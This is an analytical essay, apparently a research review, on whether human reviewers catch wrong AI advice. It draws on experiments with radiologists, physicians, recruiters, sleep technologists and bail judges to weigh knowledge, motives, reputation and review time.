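If knowledge protects reviewers, experienced ones should resist wrong advice better than novices. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that they believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

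The table gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly. The last column is a d′ calculated from these averages. It is a minimum, because a radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion but chose another wrong category counts as having accepted the suggestion.

| Experience | Correct with right suggestions | Correct with wrong suggestions | d′, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.0 |
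| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.2 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.8 |

The gap between the novices and the most experienced radiologists was less than three points when the suggestions were right and almost 26 points when they were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rejected right suggestions about as often as the novices did, so stubbornness alone doesn't explain the difference. They were better at telling which suggestions to reject, as the knowledge view predicts.

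Even so, the very experienced group got more than half of those mammograms wrong. Sánchez points out that the AI was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for any patient. The figures also don't show how the same radiologists would have rated those 12 mammograms without a suggestion. If the images were unusually hard, the AI didn't cause all of the fall in accuracy.

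A later trial tested 44 physicians registered in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot.

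Physicians who got unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who got the flawed set scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Physicians put the right diagnosis first on 90.5% of cases with the unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set. If all of that difference arose on the three altered cases, physicians with the flawed set still put the right diagnosis first on about 62% of them, which would mean that they usually either recognised the error or had not looked at it.

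The trial had no group working without AI. Physicians with unaltered advice could read a good answer off the screen and the others could not, so some of the 14-point difference may come from lacking that help rather than from being misled. The trial also can't show whether the course helped, because, as Sánchez notes, every participant had taken it.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes a study in which a language model's explanations raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the advice was bad, and the protection grew with clinical experience. This need not contradict the trial in Pakistan, because a doctor who ignores a bad recommendation does no worse than she would alone but still scores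 below a colleague who received a good one.

Reviewers also need knowledge to accept good advice. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance, while the model alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so doctors who could not solve a case could not readily tell that the model had. Goh and colleagues did not test this explanation, and some physicians may instead have written poor prompts.

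If reviewers lack information, supplying it should help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians saw how accurate the chatbot was on standard tests, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the judgments of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations.

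That improvement came from outside information about particular cases, which is what reviewers need according to the knowledge view. But a red light also directs a busy doctor's attention, and the researchers describe the signal as a cue for selective attention. Physicians who already knew enough to catch the error might have needed only the prompt. A light that marked recommendations at random would have helped separate the two explanations, since it would have drawn attention without giving any information.

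### How the means of checking erode

Working with an AI can also change what reviewers know. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had people classify images of tissue, each a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells. For half the participants, more dark cells than light ones meant that the patient had a made-up disease. For the other half, more light cells meant disease. Everyone practised their rule first.

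Some people then saw a label from a simulated AI above each image. The label was always wrong for one kind of image, which had a 40/60 split between the two colours, and right for the rest. Vicente and Matute call this AI biased because its errors were systematic, although it did not favour or disfavour any group. In the first experiment, with 169 students, people with the AI misclassified an average of 2.21 of the ten 40/60 images, compared with 0.69 for people without it.

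In the second and third experiments, people who had used the AI then worked without it. In the second, they got 35% of the problem images wrong with the AI and 18% wrong afterwards, while people who had never used it got about 5% wrong in the later phase. In the third, the error rate hardly fell, from 37% with the AI to 33% without it. People also carried the AI's error over to images they had not seen before. When an image was split exactly 50/50, so that the rule gave no answer, those who had worked with the AI leaned more towards its mistaken label.

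Reviewers who absorb a system's mistakes in this way can no longer check it independently. Their agreement with the AI looks like confirmation, but both answers come from the same source. People in the experiments may have learned a new rule from the labels. That would have been fairly sensible, because the AI was right about most images and nobody told them which answers were correct.

Practice without the AI did not protect people from its mistakes, although Vicente and Matute had expected it to. In the third experiment, one group first classified 40 images alone and got 7% of the problem images wrong, so they could do the task. Their error rate rose to 37% when they then saw the AI's recommendations. Of all the participants in that experiment, 80.7% said afterwards that they had noticed mistakes in the recommendations. Lack of knowledge cannot explain why they followed the labels, unless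 seeing the AI disagree made them doubt what they knew.

Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence of skill loss outside the laboratory. Budzyń and colleagues compared the work of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced AI that flags growths during colonoscopy. The share of colonoscopies without AI in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors might have lost skill or got used to waiting for a prompt, but the researchers did not assign the AI at random, so a change in the mix of patients could also have caused the fall.

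### When nobody learns that the advice was wrong

People may also never develop the knowledge to tell good advice from bad. In four experiments by Jones and colleagues, people first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, averaging about 49% correct in the first two experiments. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, which was a chatbot in most conditions. In each of the first four conversations, a "helpful" chatbot argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" one for the wrong answer. In the fifth, the chatbot always disagreed with the person.

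The table shows how often people adopted the chatbot's answer in that last conversation. In the first two experiments, they had felt unsure about the question, and the chatbot was right about half the time. In the third, they had started with the right answer and were 95% confident in it on average, and the chatbot was always wrong.

| Last question | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Helpful chatbot | Unhelpful chatbot |
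|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (first experiment) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure (second experiment) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Right and confident (third experiment) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Right and confident (third experiment) | No | 38% | 48% |

When people got no feedback, the chatbot was no less persuasive after giving four wrong answers in a row. The instructions had told people that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically, but this was evidently not enough on questions where they had little basis for judging the answers.

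Feedback helped people to distrust a bad adviser, but in the third experiment it also made people with a reliable chatbot more likely to give up correct answers. Those who had learned that their chatbot was reliable did so 67% of the time, compared with 38% for people whose equally reliable chatbot came without feedback. In signal detection terms, a good track record moves people's threshold, so they are less likely to suspect that a particular answer is wrong. Hiring managers who learn that a tool has done well are in the same position when it misjudges an applicant.

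Knowledge of the question itself worked differently. People could tell true arguments from false ones to some extent, but only on questions where they already had firm views. In the first two experiments, the opening conversation was about something people had felt sure of. When the chatbot disagreed with them, it persuaded them 84% of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 57% if it was not, so people who were confidently right held out more often than people who were confidently wrong. On the last question of the first experiment, where people had been only 21% confident on average, the difference disappeared (76% for true answers and 82% for false ones).

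### Experts in a hurry

Someone who thinks effort matters most can accept much of this and still object that people often fail to use what they know. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI failed to flag, the median reader found 71% when working alone and 39% when working with the AI. The study was small, and its designers deliberately included many AI errors. But the same readers worked in both conditions, so a lack of expertise cannot explain the cancers they found alone and missed with the AI.

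*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites 2025 reviews in which automation bias was more common under time pressure and also affected highly experienced practitioners. An expert with 20 seconds to read a scan may know what would reveal the error but not have time to look for it. Sánchez reports that knowledge gaps and cognitive biases contribute to diagnostic mistakes in general to a similar degree, and that training aimed only at reducing bias has had inconsistent results.

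Knowledge also reduces the effort needed to check advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output gets harder to verify, and that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often. A specialist may see at a glance what a trainee would need half an hour with a textbook to establish. If both have two minutes, the trainee will look as though she didn't try, although she may have worked as hard as the specialist. Experience may therefore protect people partly because checking takes them less effort. If so, giving novices more time should narrow the gap between them and the experts, as long as they have a textbook or another source to check the advice against.

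## The view that preferences and reputation decide which advice is contradicted

On this view, an expert with the knowledge and time to contradict advice must also want to. People contradict advice that conflicts with their preferences or threatens their reputation, and let other advice stand whether it is right or wrong. A recruiter may see that a score is too low but leave it alone because she already had doubts about that kind of applicant, or because changing it would mean explaining herself to the manager who bought the software. She may also change a score she has no good reason to doubt, so that she doesn't look like someone the software could replace.

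Thinking more doesn't necessarily fix this, because people can use thought to defend a conclusion as well as to test one. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach cite research in which people gave too much weight to information that supported their beliefs and too little to information that contradicted them. If the recruiter welcomes a low score, she might glance at the file, find a gap in the applicant's employment and stop. If the score annoys her, she may read the whole file looking for reasons the gap doesn't matter. She then thinks hard only when she already wants to reject the advice.

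An algorithm can also make a prejudice easier to act on. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach mention a suggestion by Gattino and colleagues that people who would not openly disadvantage an outgroup may still do so when they have a socially acceptable way, such as following a score. A recruiter could then disadvantage a candidate by leaving a low score unchanged, without marking the candidate down herself.

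In signal detection terms, such a reviewer has a different threshold for each group. The table shows an invented example in which she sees as much advice about applicants she prefers as about others.

| Advice the reviewer sees | Overrides of wrong advice | Overrides of right advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable to applicants she prefers | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Unfavourable to other applicants | 31% | 7% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
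| All advice together | 50% | 19% | 0.9 | 0.4 |

She distinguishes wrong advice from right equally well for both groups, but she catches more than twice as many of the errors that hurt the applicants she prefers as of those that hurt the other group. The results in the bottom row could come from any slightly cautious reviewer, so finding her bias requires scoring the two groups separately.

If this view is right, how often reviewers override advice should change with who gains from it and who is watching, even when the case and the reviewers' knowledge stay the same.

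### Why a single case can hide the bias

Suppose four applicants are equally qualified and only two can be interviewed, so any pair would be equally defensible. If the AI recommends the two White applicants, it has not misjudged either of them. A recruiter who rereads all four files will correctly find that the recommended pair is well qualified, and will approve the choice with more confidence.

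The bias is visible only across many choices. Suppose the AI favours White applicants on 75% of shortlists, all drawn from equally qualified pools. A recruiter who sees it favour them on three of the first four shortlists has learned very little, because an even-handed AI would favour them on at least three of four about 31% of the time. If it favours them on 15 of the first 20, she has good grounds for suspicion, because an even-handed AI would reach 15 or more only about 2% of the time, but by then she has already approved 20 shortlists. She would also have had to keep count, which few people do without a reason, such as a reward for finding bias.

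In real offices, the count is harder to interpret because qualified applicants rarely divide evenly between groups. And if five recruiters each handle four of the 20 shortlists, none of them sees the pattern across all 20.

In cases like these, a recruiter's motives have the most room to affect her decision, because nothing in the file favors one candidate over another. If she prefers one group, she can accept the AI's choice when it suits her and find a respectable reason to change it when it doesn't. The AI also has the most room to influence the decision, because a recruiter with no preference of her own has no reason to refuse its recommendation and may sensibly treat it as a tie-breaker.

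### Equally qualified applicants and a biased AI

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) built an experiment around such ties. They recruited 528 people online in the United States, who completed 1,526 usable hiring scenarios for 16 occupations. Half of the occupations were high-status, such as construction manager, and half were low-status, such as housekeeper.

In each scenario, people had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three men to interview. Two of the applicants were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The résumés indicated race through names and membership of student and heritage associations. A separate group of raters had scored the work histories, and Wilson and colleagues used the four closest in quality for each job. The fifth applicant was plainly unqualified. Anyone who avoided him had to favour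 one group, by choosing either two White applicants and one other or the reverse.

People first chose without AI, then saw simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. Neutral advice recommended one applicant from each of the two groups. Severely biased advice recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other. For the moderate level, Wilson and colleagues had three real language models screen résumés and copied the rate at which the models preferred White applicants. They also tested the same rate in reverse.

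The table gives the share of AI recommendations that favoured White applicants and the estimated share of human choices that did.

| Advice | AI, high-status jobs | People, high-status jobs | AI, low-status jobs | People, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias towards White applicants | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
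| Moderate bias towards other applicants | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias towards White applicants | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Severe bias towards other applicants | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

With neutral or moderately biased advice, people's choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. With severely biased advice, their choices were slightly less biased than the AI's, but for high-status jobs they still chose the group the AI favoured about 90% of the time.

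By agreeing with the AI, people passed on its racial preference, though each shortlist was defensible on its own. Nobody chose a worse applicant over a better one by agreeing, so these figures don't measure overreliance on bad advice as the earlier experiments did, and d′ can't be calculated. People also had almost no chance of spotting a pattern, because each saw only one shortlist with moderate bias and one with severe bias.

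The results count against the view that preferences decide which advice people contradict. If people accepted advice because it matched their stereotypes, they should have resisted an AI that favoured Black, Asian or Hispanic applicants for high-status jobs. But severe bias in that direction moved their choices by 40 points, compared with 41 for severe bias towards White applicants. Wilson and colleagues also measured stereotypes directly, using questions about the competence of each group and an implicit association test (IAT), which times how quickly people sort words and pictures when, for example, "White" and "high status" share a key. Neither score helped predict people's choices.

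The experiment provides little evidence about what happens when people act on a preference, because few participants did. Without AI, they chose White and other applicants at about equal rates, either because most had no strong preference or because they guessed that the researchers were interested in race.

Some participants said that the recommendations had not been important to their decisions. Severe bias in line with common stereotypes (White applicants for high-status jobs, others for low-status ones) moved these participants' choices by only about four points on average, compared with about 49 for severe bias against the stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues think the stereotypical bias was more obvious and therefore easier to resist. People may also have avoided choices that would make them look prejudiced, which would be a kind of reputational motive. Both explanations are tentative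 because the analysis was exploratory.

Wilson and colleagues had half of the participants take the Implicit Association Test before choosing applicants, because employers use such tests in bias training. Their main result is that taking the test first can raise the selection of applicants who don't fit the stereotype by 13%. For high-status jobs, preference for Black applicants rose by 13.0% and for Hispanic applicants by 12.7%. For Asian applicants, the change was in low-status jobs, where preference for them fell by 12.6%.

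This is more a trend than a finding, because the order of the tasks changed the difference between high-status and low-status jobs overall, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The result also averages across scenarios with and without AI, so it doesn't show that the test helped people resist biased advice in particular. IAT scores did not predict choices, so people can't have changed simply because the test exposed a bias that had been driving their decisions. They may instead have guessed what the study was about after spending five minutes sorting faces by race and status.

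Some participants also paid too little attention. They picked the unqualified applicant in 15% of the original 2,300 scenarios, and Wilson and colleagues excluded those scenarios. They excluded other scenarios because of an error in how often the AI recommended each group. The remaining participants were not professional recruiters, and most had little or no hiring experience.

### Professionals who knew that the AI was biased

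Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran a larger experiment for the European Commission, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In 2023 they recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany who make such decisions in human resources and banking. Unlike Wilson and colleagues, they had a measure of which applicant was better.

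They first paid 528 other people to act as applicants. The applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, then played a game in which they received a loan, which was tripled, and decided how much to return. The professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Those in human resources earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, and those in banking earned more if their borrower had repaid more.

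Gaudeul and colleagues compared three groups of professionals. The first chose without AI advice. The second had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the second and third groups which kind of AI they had, and warned the third group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

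The professionals followed the two systems equally often, but neither very often. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had ignored the AI. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either system. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

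The AI's influence was weak, but it was enough to change who got the jobs and loans. Professionals working alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. Advice that changes only a few choices in every hundred, but always in the same direction, can bias the overall results without any professional feeling pushed.

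The professionals knew from the warning that the generic AI used gender and nationality, but they did not follow it any less, which is hard to explain by knowledge alone. Their pay may explain part of this. They were paid for picking good performers but not for being fair, and the generic AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (about 91% against 85% on the same 528 applicants). In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals described their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge company guidelines. This is a small group of volunteers, but their answers suggest that reviewers act on their organisation's motives as well as their own.

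Accounts of the experiment differ on whether the professionals' own preferences drove their overrides. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude in their conference paper that people overrode the fair AI to favour candidates who matched their preferences. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that the fair AI did not eliminate the influence of human biases. But the analysis in the conference paper found that preferences mattered equally with and without an AI. The professionals had stated which applicants they favoured before choosing, and these statements predicted their choices to the same degree in all three groups.

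Both claims can be true. Suppose one recruiter picks the man in 60% of evenly matched pairs and another picks him in 40%. An AI that always recommends the man raises both figures by ten points, to 70% and 50%. The first recruiter now overrides the AI in 30% of pairs and the second in 50%, so overrides match preferences even though the AI moved both recruiters by the same amount. The 20-point gap between them was there before the AI gave any advice.

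Preferences did not predict choices more strongly among people with the fair AI. They should have if people were using its unbiased scores to discriminate more precisely than they could alone. In theory, a prejudiced recruiter could do this by taking a score as a reliable baseline and adjusting it in her preferred direction.

The EU's AI Act will nonetheless require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, as Laux and Ruschemeier explain. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), this duty starts on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

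### Testing for selective adherence

Selective adherence means following advice when it fits one's preferences or stereotypes and rejecting it when it doesn't. Establishing it requires evidence that advice influences people's decisions more when it is welcome. Overrides that match people's preferences are not enough, as the example of the two recruiters shows.

The idea comes from *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021). In the first experiment, people saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some thought it came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. The algorithm group was no more likely to follow the prediction, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias.

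A second experiment replicated this result and also varied the teachers' ethnic background. People were more likely to accept a prediction of low performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This effect did not differ significantly between the algorithm and the expert, so it does not appear to be specific to AI. People who accepted these predictions may have given them extra weight, or they may have already been inclined to judge minority teachers harshly and would have done so without the prediction.

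The version published in 2023 adds a third experiment, with Dutch civil servants, in which the effect did not appear. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after a scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, and it would also fit a reputational motive, since civil servants would probably not have wanted to be caught repeating the mistake. Alternatively, the original effect may be small or may not hold for officials.

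Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach tested selective adherence in their German hiring experiment. They presented eight men for each job, including two with Turkish names, and gave every applicant an equally qualified counterpart. Half the participants saw almost equal scores within each pair. The other half saw the Turkish applicants scored about ten points below their German counterparts, and then a final selection with no Turkish applicants.

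People who saw the biased scores edited more than people who saw fair scores, and were more often dissatisfied with the final selection (60% of selections, compared with 50%). Their edits also narrowed the gap between Turkish applicants and their German counterparts by roughly four of the ten points relative to the fair-score group, as estimated from the average edits. This result is much better than the American experiment's. The German participants could see all eight applicants at once with brief qualifications, so they could compare two similar men with different scores instead of choosing among equals.

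Even so, only 41% of people in the biased group said afterwards that the algorithm had favoured Germans, while 12% in the unbiased group wrongly said the same. Treating the first figure as correct detections and the second as false alarms gives a d′ of about 1.0 for participants as a whole, so they had some ability to recognise the bias but were reluctant to report it. Those who edited the scores more were no more likely to have noticed the bias. They may have corrected individual scores that looked odd without seeing what those scores had in common.

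The test of selective adherence mostly found no significant relationship. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach correlated three measures of attitudes towards Turkish people with how much participants edited the scores for each of the two jobs. Only one of the six correlations was significant, and it was weak (0.16). They interpreted it as a sign that people with warmer feelings relied less on the algorithm, but one significant result in six tests is not very surprising even by chance. The amount of editing is also a poor guide to motive because it ignores whether scores were raised or lowered. Someone who cut a Turkish applicant's score by another ten points would count as relying less on the biased algorithm, as would someone who restored the ten points the applicant had lost.

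They also report that people with more negative feelings towards Turkish people were less likely to notice the bias. That would matter because reviewers who can't see a bias they agree with won't correct it, however hard they try. But negative feelings explained only about 5% of the variation in noticing. The statistical model classified 73.5% of participants correctly, the same percentage you would get by guessing that nobody noticed a bias. It also included participants who had seen fair scores, and any of them who reported a bias were mistaken. Negative feelings may therefore have made people less willing to report bias against Turkish applicants, whether or not it was there.

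One of these experiments found selective adherence, but several others did not. People's preferences clearly affect the decisions they make with AI, but there is little sign that people who like the AI's advice give it more weight. None of the experiments varied how much people deliberated, so they don't test the claim that careful thinking serves those preferences.

### Who is watching the reviewer

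The evidence for reputation is stronger, partly because researchers can change who sees a decision more easily than they can change what people want. David Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 remote workers to categorise images with AI recommendations that were 85% accurate. The workers could win a longer contract if a human resources evaluator judged them well. For some workers, the evaluator could see how much they had relied on the AI.

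Workers whose reliance on the recommendations was visible followed them 4.5 percentage points less often, did worse at the task, and did not spend more time on it. When advice is mostly right, we would expect performance to drop if the extra overrides had little to do with the advice's quality.

The workers in Almog's study feared that relying heavily on the AI would signal a lack of confidence in their own judgment. Telling the evaluator that the workers had a strong record on the platform did not remove the effect. The watched workers spent no more time on the images and got more of them wrong, but an employer who looked only at the override rate might have concluded that they were thinking more independently.

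Reputation can also push people towards the advice. Albright (*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, 2024) studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges set the terms of a defendant's release before trial. The state has used a points system to assess defendants since 1976. In the version used from March 2011 to July 2013, scores of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high (reproduced in the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*).

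A risk score is a prediction, while a recommendation proposes what the judge should do about it. Albright separated their effects with a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions in marginal cases by 40%, or by 30–40% according to an April 2025 revision (Albright, 2025).

Albright's explanation depends on which mistakes other people can see. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a violent crime, newspapers may report it and voters may blame the judge, but nobody finds out when a judge detains someone who would have caused no trouble. Judges therefore have a personal reason to be strict. A lenient recommendation gives them what Albright calls reputational cover, because a judge who followed official advice can share the blame for a bad outcome. In the revision, she describes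 this as reducing the judge's liability for mistakes.

This account implies that judges should find it much easier to detain a defendant against lenient advice than to release one against strict advice. A mistaken detention stays hidden, but a judge who releases someone against advice would take the blame for any bad outcome alone. Thinking carefully might make a judge more aware of this danger, so that she detains against advice more often without getting any better at judging risk. Fear of blame could be one reason why most judges' overrides in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* were no better than random.

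But Albright did not observe the judges' motives and says only that her results are consistent with this explanation. Judges may also follow recommendations to save effort, or because they take them as a statement of what the state considers acceptable. In an earlier version of the analysis, judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. Fear of blame alone wouldn't produce this difference unless judges expected harsher criticism when a Black defendant reoffended. The difference looks more like the result of the two thresholds in the invented example, though judges also know things about defendants that the score leaves out.

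The effect on the wider system may also be modest. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that incarceration rates hardly changed in Kentucky and Virginia, even though risk assessment tools recommended less incarceration for a large share of defendants. Judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. These findings are compatible with Albright's, which concern marginal cases and the type of bail. But being able to cite an official recommendation may not be enough to make a judge more lenient if that judge already sees strictness as the safe choice.

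Almog's workers contradicted good advice because following it might make them look weak, while Kentucky's judges seem to have followed advice because it protected them. The reputation view can explain both, but it makes a firm prediction only when someone specifies in advance what the audience will punish. A recruiter has a reason to accept an AI's shortlist if her manager would criticize her for ignoring it, and to change it if her manager would criticize her for adding nothing, but neither concern helps her judge whether the shortlist is fair.

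## Whether longer review causes overrides or disagreement causes longer review

Suppose an employer's records show that a recruiter spends longer on the files where she overrides the AI. The extra time may have led to the overrides, in which case a minimum time per file might produce more of them, but the records fit at least two other explanations equally well.

If more time helps a reviewer find errors, she reads to the end of the file, notices a qualification that the AI missed, and changes the score. She would have accepted the AI's score if she had stopped after ten seconds.

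But the disagreement may have come before the extra time. The reviewer forms a view of the applicant, sees that the score contradicts it, and takes longer to work out which is right. The same disagreement is why she might override, since people rarely override a score they agree with.

Or the file may have been hard. A file with gaps and unfamiliar job titles takes longer to read, and both she and the AI are more likely to misjudge it. Longer reviews will then contain more mistakes, which can make it look as if too much thinking had hurt her judgment.

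### An example in which time has no effect

Suppose the recruiter reviews 100 recommendations. She agrees with 80 at once and accepts each in 10 seconds. She disagrees with the other 20, spends 20 seconds on each and overrides half of them.

Her ten overrides took 20 seconds each. Of her 90 acceptances, 80 took 10 seconds and ten took 20, for an average of about 11. An analyst would find that overrides took nearly twice as long as acceptances, and that she overrode half of the slow cases and none of the quick ones. But if her employer made her keep every file open for 20 seconds, she would spend another 13 minutes on files where she already agreed with the recommendation, and make the same ten overrides.

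Hard cases can also make longer review look harmful when it helps. Suppose a reviewer gets 95% of easy files right in 10 seconds each and 60% of hard files right in 30 seconds each. Her slow decisions are much less accurate than her quick ones, but a 10-second limit would probably make her worse at the hard files.

To separate these explanations, researchers have to control how long people review each recommendation. If longer review helps people find errors, people given more time should override more wrong recommendations without overriding more right ones. If disagreement or difficulty causes the longer review, extra time should change little. Extra time could also just make people more willing to override any recommendation, so a study has to count overrides of right recommendations too.

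### Slowing down when the AI disagrees

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 283 people's predictions of whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, people gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion (with an explanation in most groups), and then gave a final answer.

When the AI agreed with a person's first choice, the final decision took 54% as long as when it disagreed. People had committed to that choice before they saw the AI's suggestion, so the disagreement must have come before the extra time.

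People also read very little when the AI agreed with them. In the second round of their study, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation telling people to pick the wrong answer, and 87% missed it. The researchers used the easiest student in the set for this test, and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so nobody had much reason to read on.

Final answers that took under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, while those that took more than 20 seconds were right 66.8% of the time. Disagreement could produce this difference even if time had no effect, because so many of the quick answers came when people's first choices already matched the AI's. Those first choices were right 65.5% of the time, and the AI was right on about 73% of the students. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right in about 84% of the cases where they agreed. Where they disagreed,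 people's final answers would be right only about 55% of the time, given how often they switched.

First choices were right between 63% and 67% of the time, however long people took. The extra time may still have helped if people needed it to do equally well on the harder students.

In Spillner and colleagues' study, people overrode the AI when it disagreed with their first answer and they kept that answer. They overrode 66% of the wrong suggestions that contradicted them and 52% of the right ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.36. Spillner and colleagues did not report whether people who took longer were better at telling wrong suggestions from right ones.

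They did find that it matters when people spend the time. People who took longer over their first choice were more likely to stick to it. Taking longer after seeing the AI's suggestion made people, if anything, more likely to switch to it, although that result could be due to chance. A log that records only the total time per file would not separate time spent before the suggestion from time spent after it.

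A larger experiment found a clearer link between how long people took after seeing advice and their movement towards the AI. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied how people revise their beliefs when they don't know how an adviser produces its advice (the "DGP", or data-generating process). They showed 377 people 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that the person pictured was over 21. An AI assistant then labelled the face "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and people could change their estimate with a slider.

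People left their estimate unchanged 78.6% of the time. Those who took longer after seeing the advice were more likely to change their estimate, and they moved it further towards the AI's advice. The time they had spent on their first estimate did not, by itself, predict whether they changed it.

Kovach and colleagues warn against treating the link as an effect of time, because response time partly results from deciding whether to move the slider and how far. Someone who keeps their estimate only has to press a button. In many hiring systems, by contrast, overriding a recommendation would take more work than accepting it. If a recruiter can accept a score with one click but has to fill in a form to change it, her overrides will take longer even if she never thinks about them.

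People can also move towards the AI's answer without accepting it. When people put the chance that someone was over 21 at 10% or less and the AI said "over", their average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8%, so on average they still thought the person was probably under 21. The analysis of response times also combines right and wrong recommendations, so it can't show whether people who took longer made better use of the advice.

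### Sleep technologists under right and wrong advice

Professionals slow down too. Sleep technologists read overnight recordings of brain waves, eye movements and muscle activity, and assign a sleep stage to each short stretch. In *World of ScoreCraft* (Holm, Óskarsson and colleagues, 2025), 16 technologists classified one hour of sleep, divided into 120 stretches. Each did this four times, twice with a traditional laboratory recording and twice with one from a device that patients put on themselves at home.

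In two of the four sessions, half of the stretches came with a suggested stage. A symbol labeled each suggestion as coming from an AI or a human expert, but one human technologist had produced them all, apart from errors that the researchers added. The label made no significant difference to accuracy, so the results concern advice in general more than AI advice in particular.

| Recording | Suggestion | Correct classifications | Average time per stretch |
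|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | None | 85.4% | 2.0 seconds |
| Traditional | Right | 90.8% | 1.9 seconds |
| Traditional | Wrong | 82.1% | 2.2 seconds |
| Self-applied | None | 81.5% | 2.0 seconds |
| Self-applied | Right | 88.0% | 2.1 seconds |
| Self-applied | Wrong | 74.2% | 2.2 seconds |

The technologists were slowest and least accurate when the suggestion was wrong. The size of the delay is uncertain because the same paper's breakdown by label gives averages of 2.2 to 3.0 seconds for wrong suggestions, which is hard to reconcile with the figures in the table. But the suggestion's correctness had a highly significant effect on time.

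Disagreement explains this pattern well. A technologist who can see the correct stage notices that the suggestion differs and takes time to decide between them. She usually decides correctly but sometimes accepts the wrong suggestion, so the group is slower and less accurate than it would have been without advice.

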